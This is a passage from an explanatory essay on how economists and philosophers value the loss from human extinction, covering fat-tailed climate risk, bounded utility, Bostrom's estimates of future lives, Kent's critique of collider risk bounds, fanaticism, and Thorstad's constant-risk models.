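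Nordhaus also looked for evidence about the tails, and estimated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12 °C. Weitzman had already considered a limit of this kind but thought it would not help much, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

Data on economic collapses are more directly relevant. In the worked case, the chance of consumption falling below a fraction x of today's was x. If that chance is x^k instead, expected marginal utility is infinite only when η is at least k. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and concluded that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

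His figures for the deepest falls are less reassuring, with k at about 2.3 or 2.4, between the two values of η that Pindyck uses. But these estimates are very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed at once. National slumps are therefore weak evidence about a global catastrophe, whether or not the figures are reassuring.

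Nordhaus also objects that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, Δp is zero for them, and the harm they would do is no reason to spend more on asteroid defence.

### Other ways to value a collapse

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepts that marginal utility becomes very large as consumption approaches zero, since zero consumption usually means death. But he argues that very large is quite different from infinite. Marginal utility might level off at the value of a statistical life, or at some multiple of that value if the catastrophe also deprives the world of future generations.

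With such a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify paying more than a thin one. In Pindyck's example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, and η is 2. Without a limit, expected marginal utility is 13 for his thin-tailed distribution and infinite for the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising at 8 °C, where consumption is a ninth of today's, his formulas give about 12.2 for the thin tail and 11.0 for the fat one. The thin-tailed figure is higher because that distribution gives more probability to warming of a few degrees, which also does a lot of damage.

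That result depends on where the limit is. If marginal utility keeps rising until consumption falls to 1% of today's level, the thin tail still gives 13, but the fat tail gives about 63. Pindyck's limit removes the infinity, but people still have to decide how much an extra unit of consumption is worth when nearly all consumption has been lost.

Millner reaches a similar conclusion with a broader family of utility functions. A simple version adds a small constant, b, to consumption, so that marginal utility is 1/(c + b)² and stays finite even when consumption is zero. In the worked case above, expected marginal utility is then about 99 if b is 1% of today's consumption, and about 9,999 if b is 0.01%. Millner finds that for a plausible range of parameters, policy doesn't depend much on the tails. He regards this as a technical solution that leaves open the ethical question of how a society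 should value a catastrophe.

Surveys may not answer that question. Millner shows that even if every person puts a finite value on avoiding catastrophe, combining their preferences can give an unlimited social value. The result can depend heavily on the most risk-averse people, even if they are a tiny fraction of the population.

Millner also criticises the models for ignoring changes in population. They implicitly judge an outcome by average well-being, so the number of people alive makes no difference. He prefers to count each life by how far its well-being exceeds a fixed critical level. This gives catastrophes less weight in the total, but someone has to choose the level.

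### Weitzman's answer

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replies to an earlier version of Nordhaus's criticism. He concedes that the infinity is easy to remove, but argues that the number that replaces it can still be extremely large, and that its size depends on obscure choices about how to cut off the tail. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own models. If that function gives unreasonable results near zero consumption, Nordhaus's advice about extreme warming also depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

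Nordhaus had complained that there are so many possible remote catastrophes that accepting the theorem would leave people in "a sea of anxiety". Weitzman counted only about half a dozen risks comparable to climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. He judged climate change the most worrying, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He roughly estimated that, over the next two centuries, 20 °C of warming is about 10,000 times as likely as the impact of a very large asteroid.

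Weitzman also compares the dispute to advice about fire insurance. One expert tells a householder that full cover is unnecessary because so few houses of that kind burn down, and another says it is essential. If both seem equally credible, he thinks the householder should lean towards buying the cover, because being wrong without it is so much worse. That is sensible when cover is cheap, but less persuasive if it costs 83% of the householder's income.

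Weitzman ultimately asks how much it would cost to make the tail thinner, and how much thinner the spending would make it. The same questions about the premium and the risk reduction apply to any finite loss.

For some premiums, the exact value of λ hardly matters. By his formula, giving up 1% of a year's consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of catastrophe is worthwhile if λ is above about 2, and the ordinary value of a life is around 100. But if the same premium lowers the risk by only one in a million, λ has to be above about 10,000. People's choices about dangerous jobs and safer cars give some idea of what they would pay to protect their own lives. Nobody can observe the value of civilisation this way, and that value depends largely on how much future people count.

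## The view that a finite loss still outweighs any cost

Many writers on extinction do not rely on the loss being infinite. They accept that humanity will end some day, but they think so many people could live before then that the break-even reduction, C/L, is close to zero for any premium the world could afford. If they are right, treating the loss as finite instead of infinite makes almost no practical difference.

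### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for this view is a comparison that Rees borrowed from Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the first war could have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

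With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. Killing the survivors as well adds about 1% to the number of deaths. But if they would have had 10¹⁶ descendants, killing them also prevents more than a million times as many lives as the first war ended. Even if the survivors had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of rebuilding, the expected loss from killing them would be over a thousand times the loss from the first war.

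This reasoning relies on the total view. Someone who holds the person-affecting view counts only 80 million extra deaths, and that count is not an arithmetic mistake.

### Putting numbers on the future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century. Then the number of future lives is

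10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so lowering the risk by that much saves a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. Bostrom was writing about existential catastrophes, which include the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, but the calculation is the same for extinction alone.

He considered this figure conservative because it leaves out the settlement of space. He estimated that if people spread through the reachable universe, there would be at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² lives. If most future minds run on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁵² lives. The table compares these figures with the number of people alive now and gives the break-even reduction at the earlier value of $10 million a life.

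| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-billion reduction | Break-even reduction for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 8 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁻¹² |
| Biological humans across space | 10³² | 10²³ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| Minds on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴³ | 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year. Even using the Earth-bound figure, giving up an entire year's output would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion.

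The largest figure assumes that computers can have experiences, which nobody knows. Bostrom allowed for doubts of this kind by supposing that the figure had only a 1% chance of being right. He concluded that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, and he was understating his own case, since his inputs give

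10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated, partly because later dangers may end humanity long before so many people have lived.

### "Very cautious" or "extremely cautious"

In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991) describes people as extremely cautious if they refuse to do anything that may lower humanity's chance of survival. That would be the right policy if humanity's expected future welfare were infinite. If it is finite, Ng thinks people should still be very cautious but may sometimes accept a small risk for a large enough gain.

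He then had to show that it is finite. Suppose welfare is W a year today and grows at a rate i, while the probability that humanity has survived falls at a rate r. Adding up welfare over all future years, weighted by the probability of reaching them, gives

W / (r − i)

if r is greater than i. If i is at least as large as r, the sum is infinite. When Ng was writing, the world's population was growing by more than 1% a year, and he put the risk of extinction at about 0.01% a year, so the sum seemed to be infinite.

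But that growth can't last. At 1% a year, the population would multiply by more than 10⁸⁶ in 20,000 years, and human bodies would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light-years, the farthest that ships travelling at the speed of light could have reached. Each person's happiness is also limited by how much a brain can enjoy. Ng speculated that genetic engineering might raise that limit as much as a trillionfold, but past some point greater happiness would need larger brains, which also require matter.

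If the loss is finite, people can also give less weight to future generations. Suppose they care about their descendants' welfare a thousandth as much as their own. A thousandth of an infinite loss is still infinite, so they would have to act as though they cared equally. But they can treat a loss of 10¹⁶ lives as a loss of 10¹³. That is still more than a thousand times the number of people alive today, so they should remain very cautious.

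Ng later applied this reasoning to the climate in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016). He objected that economists usually ask how to divide consumption between present and later generations, when climate policy may also affect whether later generations exist. He argued that future well-being should be discounted only for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it, at 0.01% a year or less. Economists discount future consumption at about 5% a year, partly because an extra dollar will matter less to richer descendants.

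The present value of a distant benefit depends heavily on the discount rate. Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, considers a benefit of $10,000 a year that starts after 200 years and continues forever. Discounted at 5% a year, it is worth $11.56 today. A benefit of 10,000 units of well-being a year with the same timing, discounted at 0.01%, is worth about 98 million units. Ng concludes that, over a very wide range of assumptions, the benefits of measures against extinction are many thousands of times their costs.

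That conclusion still depends on how far the measures reduce the risk. A rate of 0.01% gives the whole future the weight of 10,000 years. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, that is 8 × 10¹¹ lives, so a premium of $1 trillion breaks even if it reduces the risk by about one in 8 million. For the benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the measures have to reduce the risk by about one in 8,000. Ng argues that nobody can rule out extinction from extreme warming. That is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't show that a particular policy would reduce it by that much.

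He also notes that a higher risk of extinction can make people either more or less willing to pay. A danger that nobody can prevent makes the future worth less, so people have less reason to invest in it, while a preventable danger gives them more to gain from prevention. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* adds the risk of extinction to a model of the climate and the economy, and finds that this risk influences the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage does. In that model, people who prefer a larger population usually favour stronger action.

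### The collider at Brookhaven

Around 1999, some people feared that RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might destroy the Earth. RHIC was built to smash gold nuclei together. In theory, a collision might produce a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter. If the strangelet were stable enough and negatively charged, it could absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

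Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this was impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence that didn't rely entirely on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and astronomers don't see stars turning into strange matter. A group led by Arnon Dar used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 50 million). They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

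The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he multiplies the bound by the 6 billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most pessimistic bound, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. In an early version of its paper, that group had said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed the remark after Kent criticised it. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

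The figure of 120 is the most the bound allows, and the true number may be zero. Kent accepts that the theoretical arguments may be enough to show the collider was safe. He asks only whether the bound is reassuring without them, and he tests this by asking whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly as high as the bound allows.

Kent thinks that comparing the risk to 120 certain deaths, if anything, understates how bad it is. He assumes that people are averse to risk and that killing a number of people is at least that many times as bad as killing one. On these assumptions, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. Economists disagree about whether risk aversion always favours prevention, but Kent's main comparison depends only on expected deaths.

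He then compares the bound with British policy on radioactive waste. The regulator wanted the yearly risk of serious harm to people near a disposal site to be below one in a million, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, the policy accepts at most

5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year

Dividing by 6 billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent concludes that a consistent policy would keep the yearly risk of killing everyone well below that. Dar's bound works out to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times too high.

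If the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years count as well, the loss is ten million times larger, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admits that counting them is controversial, though the radiation rules he cites require at least as much protection for future people as for people now.

Kent's limits are much stricter than the test used here. At $10 million a life, a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year to 6 billion people has an expected cost of $60 a year. With 10¹⁷ future lives and a risk of 10⁻²², the expected cost is $100 a year. Both amounts are trivial for a laboratory. His comparison shows that the physicists' bound was inconsistent with radiation policy, but radiation policy may itself require spending more to reduce a risk than the reduction is worth.

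The bound is alarming even without the radiation rules. If only people alive at the time count, it allows 120 expected deaths, valued at $1.2 billion, which the scientific results might conceivably justify. If 10¹⁷ future lives count, it allows 2 billion expected deaths, which no likely discovery would justify.

### Objections to Kent's limits

One objection Kent discusses is that he ignores what people gain from the experiment. He replies that he has partly allowed for this, since people would refuse to let a collider kill 120 people even after considering what physicists might learn. But he concedes that a discovery could one day save or make possible a vast number of lives. A small chance of that might offset a small chance of catastrophe, and his strictest limits might then be too strict. He adds that the benefits could justify taking a risk but could not make it negligible.

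Critics also say that people who took such limits seriously would have to give up many ordinary activities as well as colliders. Kent thinks this worry is premature, because physicists at Brookhaven could have done more theoretical work and started with cautious trial experiments, which would almost certainly have lowered the bound. This would have taken time, so Kent is in effect asking physicists to accept a delay in return for a lower bound.

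Others object that people don't live only to avoid death. People climb mountains, for example, and perhaps humanity should also accept some danger for the sake of a better life. Kent finds this arguable, but says policymakers count lives because people agree more about the value of lives than about most other things.

Several officials at CERN and Brookhaven considered an objection called the "asteroid test". An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one, or much smaller in a stricter version. Kent replies that a company whose product killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the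 natural risk is not fixed. People can use this comparison to decide which danger to work on first, but they still have to ask whether each risk is worth taking.

Kent also writes that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

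### How the trouble with infinity returns

The main objection to this view is that it can justify almost any sacrifice to prevent an enormous finite loss. Suppose a government can either save a billion lives for certain or spend the money on reducing the risk of extinction. If extinction would cost 10¹⁶ lives, then on this view reducing the risk is better whenever it lowers the risk by more than one in 10 million. If there is a 1% chance that extinction would cost 10⁵² lives, a reduction of just over 10⁻⁴¹ is enough.

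No evidence could show that a project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁴¹, or even that it doesn't raise the risk by the same amount. Almost anything people do, such as building or closing a school, might change the probability of extinction by that much. Elster's difficulty with an infinite loss therefore also arises in practice with a finite one, because every option carries some remote risk of extinction, and these risks would outweigh everything else.

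Treating the loss from extinction as finite rather than infinite solves one problem, because people can again rank the projects whose effects they can estimate. But as long as further spending reduces the risk by even a tiny amount, they still have no reason to stop at any level of spending they could bear.

Bostrom described an extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life in return. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that the mugger can and will deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more.

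One reply is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promises get bigger. If each tenfold increase in the reward makes the promise more than ten times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. This reply works against many muggers but is less helpful when the stakes are the future of humanity. For 10⁵² lives to count no more than 10¹⁶, people would have to give the larger figure a probability of only 10⁻³⁶. That requires extraordinary confidence about whether people will settle space and whether computers can have experiences.

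### Recklessness or timidity

Anyone who wants to avoid these conclusions has to stop making the trade at some point. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard that is with a story about a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The swap looks excellent, so the man agrees. The devil next offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and he agrees again. After 50,000 swaps, he holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies soon afterwards.

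Each swap multiplied the prize by ten and lowered its probability by only a thousandth, yet together they exchanged a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness.** For any finite gain, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some larger finite gain at that probability is better than the first gain for certain.
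- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the size of a gain makes up for even a very slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

Recklessness is essentially what this debate calls fanaticism. Few people want to give up transitivity, because someone who does could prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. The remaining option is timidity, which usually means putting an upper limit on value or ignoring very small probabilities.

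### Putting a limit on value

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that people can compare gambles by their expected utility. If the number has an upper limit, economists say that utility is bounded. For example, the utility of a future with n lives might be

U(n) = n / (1 + n/10¹²)

When the number of lives is small, each extra life adds about one unit of utility. As the number grows, U approaches 10¹² but never reaches it. A future of 10¹⁶ lives has a utility of 0.9999 × 10¹², and one of 10⁵² lives adds only another 0.01%, so the figures for space settlement no longer matter much. At $10 million a unit, a $100 billion premium breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by about one in 100 million. That is a small reduction, but some real proposals might not achieve it.

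One problem with such a limit is that the value of present lives may depend on things nobody can affect. Suppose astronomers learned that 10¹⁶ people had already lived good lives in a distant galaxy. The formula would then put the world's total value very close to the limit. The deaths of all 8 billion people on Earth would reduce that value by only about 80 units, as much as 80 deaths would if nobody else had ever lived. Losing another 10¹⁶ future lives would reduce it by about 50 million units. Beckstead and Thomas find it deeply implausible that helping a billion very poor people could become trivial because of good things that happened in other galaxies.

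A limit also makes people strangely unwilling to gamble. Another of their examples offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close to the limit, the extra hour of misery outweighs all the extra years, so the first toss is better.

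A limit on value doesn't get rid of all long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, but if it was terrible, helping even a few people adds much more. A policy that helps a few people only if the past was terrible may therefore be better than one that helps everyone if it was good.

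These problems are serious, but each arises because lives beyond some number count for less. Someone who thinks that the hundred-billionth generation matters less than the second will accept a limit more easily than someone who thinks that every life counts the same. Anyone who accepts a limit still has to say where it is, and they can't find that out by observation.

### Ignoring small probabilities

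The other approach is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century. In its simplest form, the rule gives different results depending on how finely people divide the possible outcomes. A guaranteed year of happy life can be divided into a trillion slightly different versions, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. If the threshold is one in a billion, someone who divides the year this way has to ignore every version.

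Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the best and worst outcomes. People rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignore those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold. This avoids the problem of description, but a small difference in probability at the threshold can still outweigh a huge difference in value. A chance of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a slightly higher chance of improving one life if the threshold falls between the two probabilities.

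The repaired rule would let Pascal keep his wallet, but it limits spending against extinction less than one might expect. It can exclude unlikely estimates of how large the future might be, but not tiny reductions in a large risk. If the chance of extinction is 10%, for example, cutting it to 9.9999999% changes the odds of something quite likely, so the rule still counts the full reduction of one in a billion.

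A cruder rule would ignore any project that changes the probability of extinction by less than, say, one in a million. Suppose a thousand projects would each lower it by one in two million. The rule would reject all of them, although together they would lower the probability by one in 2,000 and save an expected 4 million of the people now alive.

### The costs and defence of fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that accepting recklessness creates its own problem, because it lets infinite values dominate again. If a tiny chance of some huge finite gain is better than a modest certain one, then the same tiny chance of an infinite gain must be better still. A reckless person therefore prefers any chance of an infinite future, however remote, to any finite benefit. Someone who replaces an infinite loss with a huge finite one, but still maximizes expected value without limit, escapes the old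 argument only if they are completely certain that the future is finite. Beckstead and Thomas add that it is unclear how much this affects ordinary decisions, since two everyday options may offer the same chance of an infinite gain.

Recklessness also conflicts with the very plausible principle that a prospect is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible outcome of that gamble. Consider a gamble with a ½ chance of one prize, a ¼ chance of a larger one, an ⅛ chance of a still larger one, and so on without end. If the prizes grow fast enough, recklessness implies that the gamble's chance of each prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The whole gamble is then better than every prize it offers, so the principle implies that it is better than itself.

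*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. It begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research that might help people use Freeman Dyson's ideas to bring infinitely many happy lives into existence. The research could have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success. A fanatic chooses the research. Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong, but says that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

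Those mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a risk of 1%, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who dismisses a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, which no experiment could test. Wilkinson therefore also offers arguments that don't depend on intuitions about particular gambles.

One of them concerns scale. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism because they think a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Suppose they also think that such a chance of some enormous prize is better than saving one life for certain. If both payoffs are multiplied by a thousand, the certain option saves 1,000 lives and the gamble is no longer better. Wilkinson finds this change in ranking absurd if each additional life has the same value.

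If the enormous prize is not better than saving one life, or than any smaller certain benefit, there must be two arbitrarily close probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Even a tiny error in estimating a probability could then matter more than any number of lives.

Someone who puts a limit on value will accept that scale matters. That seems less absurd than Wilkinson suggests, given what a fanatic has to accept about the donor and the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas conclude more cautiously that every available theory has some implausible results. It would be odd to set a budget for preventing extinction using an argument that works only if one of these disputed theories is true.

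### When the objection applies

Much of the case for prevention does not need one. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a thousand saves an expected 8 million of the people now alive, which is worth $80 trillion at $10 million a life. It remains worthwhile under the limit on value described above, and under a rule that ignores changes in probability below one in a million. Acting on such risks is ordinary, since householders already insure against risks of roughly one in a thousand.

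The objection becomes stronger as the reduction in extinction risk gets smaller. A $100 billion premium is worth paying for the sake of people alive today if it lowers the risk by more than 1.25 in a million. For reductions between that and one in a trillion, the case depends on valuing the people who might live on Earth over the next billion years. Below one in a trillion, the payment is justified only if we also count people who might settle space or minds that might run on computers. Nobody can estimate a reduction that small well enough to tell it from zero, so the case for paying rests entirely on the size of the loss.

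A tiny reduction in risk is less suspicious when it is a share of a larger one. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs up to $400 billion and would, on their cautious estimate, lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a thousand. A $2,000 contribution pays for five billionths of the programme, and so for a reduction of five in a trillion, which looks like the odds the mugger offers. But 200 million such contributions would pay for the whole programme and achieve the whole reduction, whereas 200 million people who gave the mugger their wallets would almost certainly get nothing.

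## The view that continuing risk and discounting keep the loss modest

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives depends on humanity surviving for a billion years. But people who avoid extinction this year still face a risk of extinction every year after that. If those risks stay high, humanity will probably die out long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so extinction now would mean losing much less than a billion years of human life. A discount rate shrinks the loss in the same way.

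One formula covers both effects. Suppose every year of human history has the same value, v. Let h be the yearly hazard rate and d the discount rate. The chance that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht), and value at that time gets a weight of e^(−dt). Adding up the years until some final date T gives the loss from extinction now:

L = ∫₀ᵀ v e^(−(h+d)t) dt = v(1 − e^(−(h+d)T)) / (h + d)

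In the table, T is one billion years. The last column gives the break-even reduction for a premium of a thousandth of a year's value.

| h + d, per year | Loss, in years of present value | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 630 million | 1.6 in a trillion |

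The date of the Earth's end makes almost no difference to most of these rows. If h + d is one in a million a year, the loss is about a million years' value whether plants have 100 million years left, as Lovelock and Whitfield thought, or nearly 1.9 billion. The date sets the size of the loss only if h + d is near one in a billion a year or lower. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year, which is a thousand times higher. Unless people learn to prevent natural disasters too, that risk limits L to about a million years' value.

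### The value of reducing a constant risk

Ord described a simple model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler, whom later writers cite as Adamczewski, developed a similar model in *The expected value of the long-term future*. The philosopher David Thorstad then worked out the model's consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023). All three wrote about existential risk, but the model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

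The model counts in centuries. Let v now be the value of one century, and let r be the probability of extinction in each century. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v, and it may then get through the next one, and so on. The value of getting through this century is therefore

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

That is the loss, L, if humanity goes extinct now. Suppose a premium removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The risk reduction, Δp, is then f × r, and the expected benefit is

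Δp × L = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Because the risk r cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only one century. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the rescued future by the same proportion.

Lowering the risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a year of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and 50 years if it is 0.2%. In a summary for an Oxford blog, Thorstad concludes that people who stress that the danger is great may be helping their opponents' case.

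The result also holds up fairly well if the protection lasts longer. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every future century is worth

(v/r) × f/(1 − f)

If the risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

A century of survival is a small gain compared with 10¹⁶ lives, but it is still a large one. Suppose a year of humanity's survival is worth only what the world produces in it, about $100 trillion. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth f × $10¹⁶, so a premium of $100 billion breaks even if it removes 1/100,000 of the risk. Thorstad uses the model to argue against the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable, but he accepts that some of the spending may be well worth its cost.

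### Thorstad's objections to the large estimates

Thorstad applies this reasoning to particular estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), an early version of his article on the subject. The first mistake he finds is in Bostrom's calculation, where lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 10⁸ lives. That is true only of the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century has to satisfy

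(1 − r)^(10⁷) = 10⁻⁸

which makes r about 1.8 in a million. Many of the writers who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction that looks tiny therefore requires a huge improvement in safety, and every later generation has to maintain it. If people aim for an average of one in a million per century but run a risk of one in ten in this century, 100,000 later generations would have to take no risk at all to make up for it.

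Bostrom's scenario has a billion people alive at a time. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to 4 billion. At 1% it is about 100 billion, and at 0.1% about a trillion.

Thorstad's second objection is that people who estimate the value of removing one danger often ignore all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for a million years. In one version, the biological risk is 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century, and the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds other dangers that bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme works only in this century, the cost is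 $35,000 to $100,000. He estimates that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100.

This comparison combines a very low biological risk with a very high total risk. People who believe in a total of 20% usually think that engineered diseases account for much of it. Thorstad's formula for a programme that works only in this century is

years of life saved = 10¹² × 0.01b/r

where b is the biological risk, r is the total risk and 10¹² is the number of years that 10 billion people live in a century. If b is 5% and r is 20%, the programme saves 2.5 billion years of life at $100 each, as cheaply as the health charities. His objection is sound, but its effect depends on how much of the total risk the programme addresses.

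The third mistake is to count how many people the Earth could support instead of how many will probably be born. Women in many countries now have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Adding 30 billion people to the 8 billion now alive makes the loss less than five times as large as counting only present people.

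Some groups have more children than others and may become a larger share of the population, which would reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children often don't follow their parents' example. Still, nobody can predict how many children people will want in a thousand years, so the estimate of 30 billion is hardly more reliable than 10¹⁶. If 30 billion were right, persuading people to have more children might add as many future people as preventing extinction would.

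### If later centuries are worth more

Defenders of the larger estimates can drop the assumption that every century has the same value. Later centuries may have more people, living longer and better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r. If value grows with the square or the cube of time, the benefit is larger still. Growth would be roughly cubic if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in centuries of present value.

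| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Growth can make preventing extinction enormously valuable, but mainly if the risk of extinction is low. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy much growth.

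The speed of growth also matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health now with spending it on preventing extinction over the next thousand years. He assumed people would afterwards settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that preventing extinction was better if the yearly risk was below 0.0135%. Thorstad thinks settlers would take about a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on. With that change, preventing extinction is better only if the yearly risk is below 0.00145%.

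### If the danger is temporary

Ord and others think the risk is high now but will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

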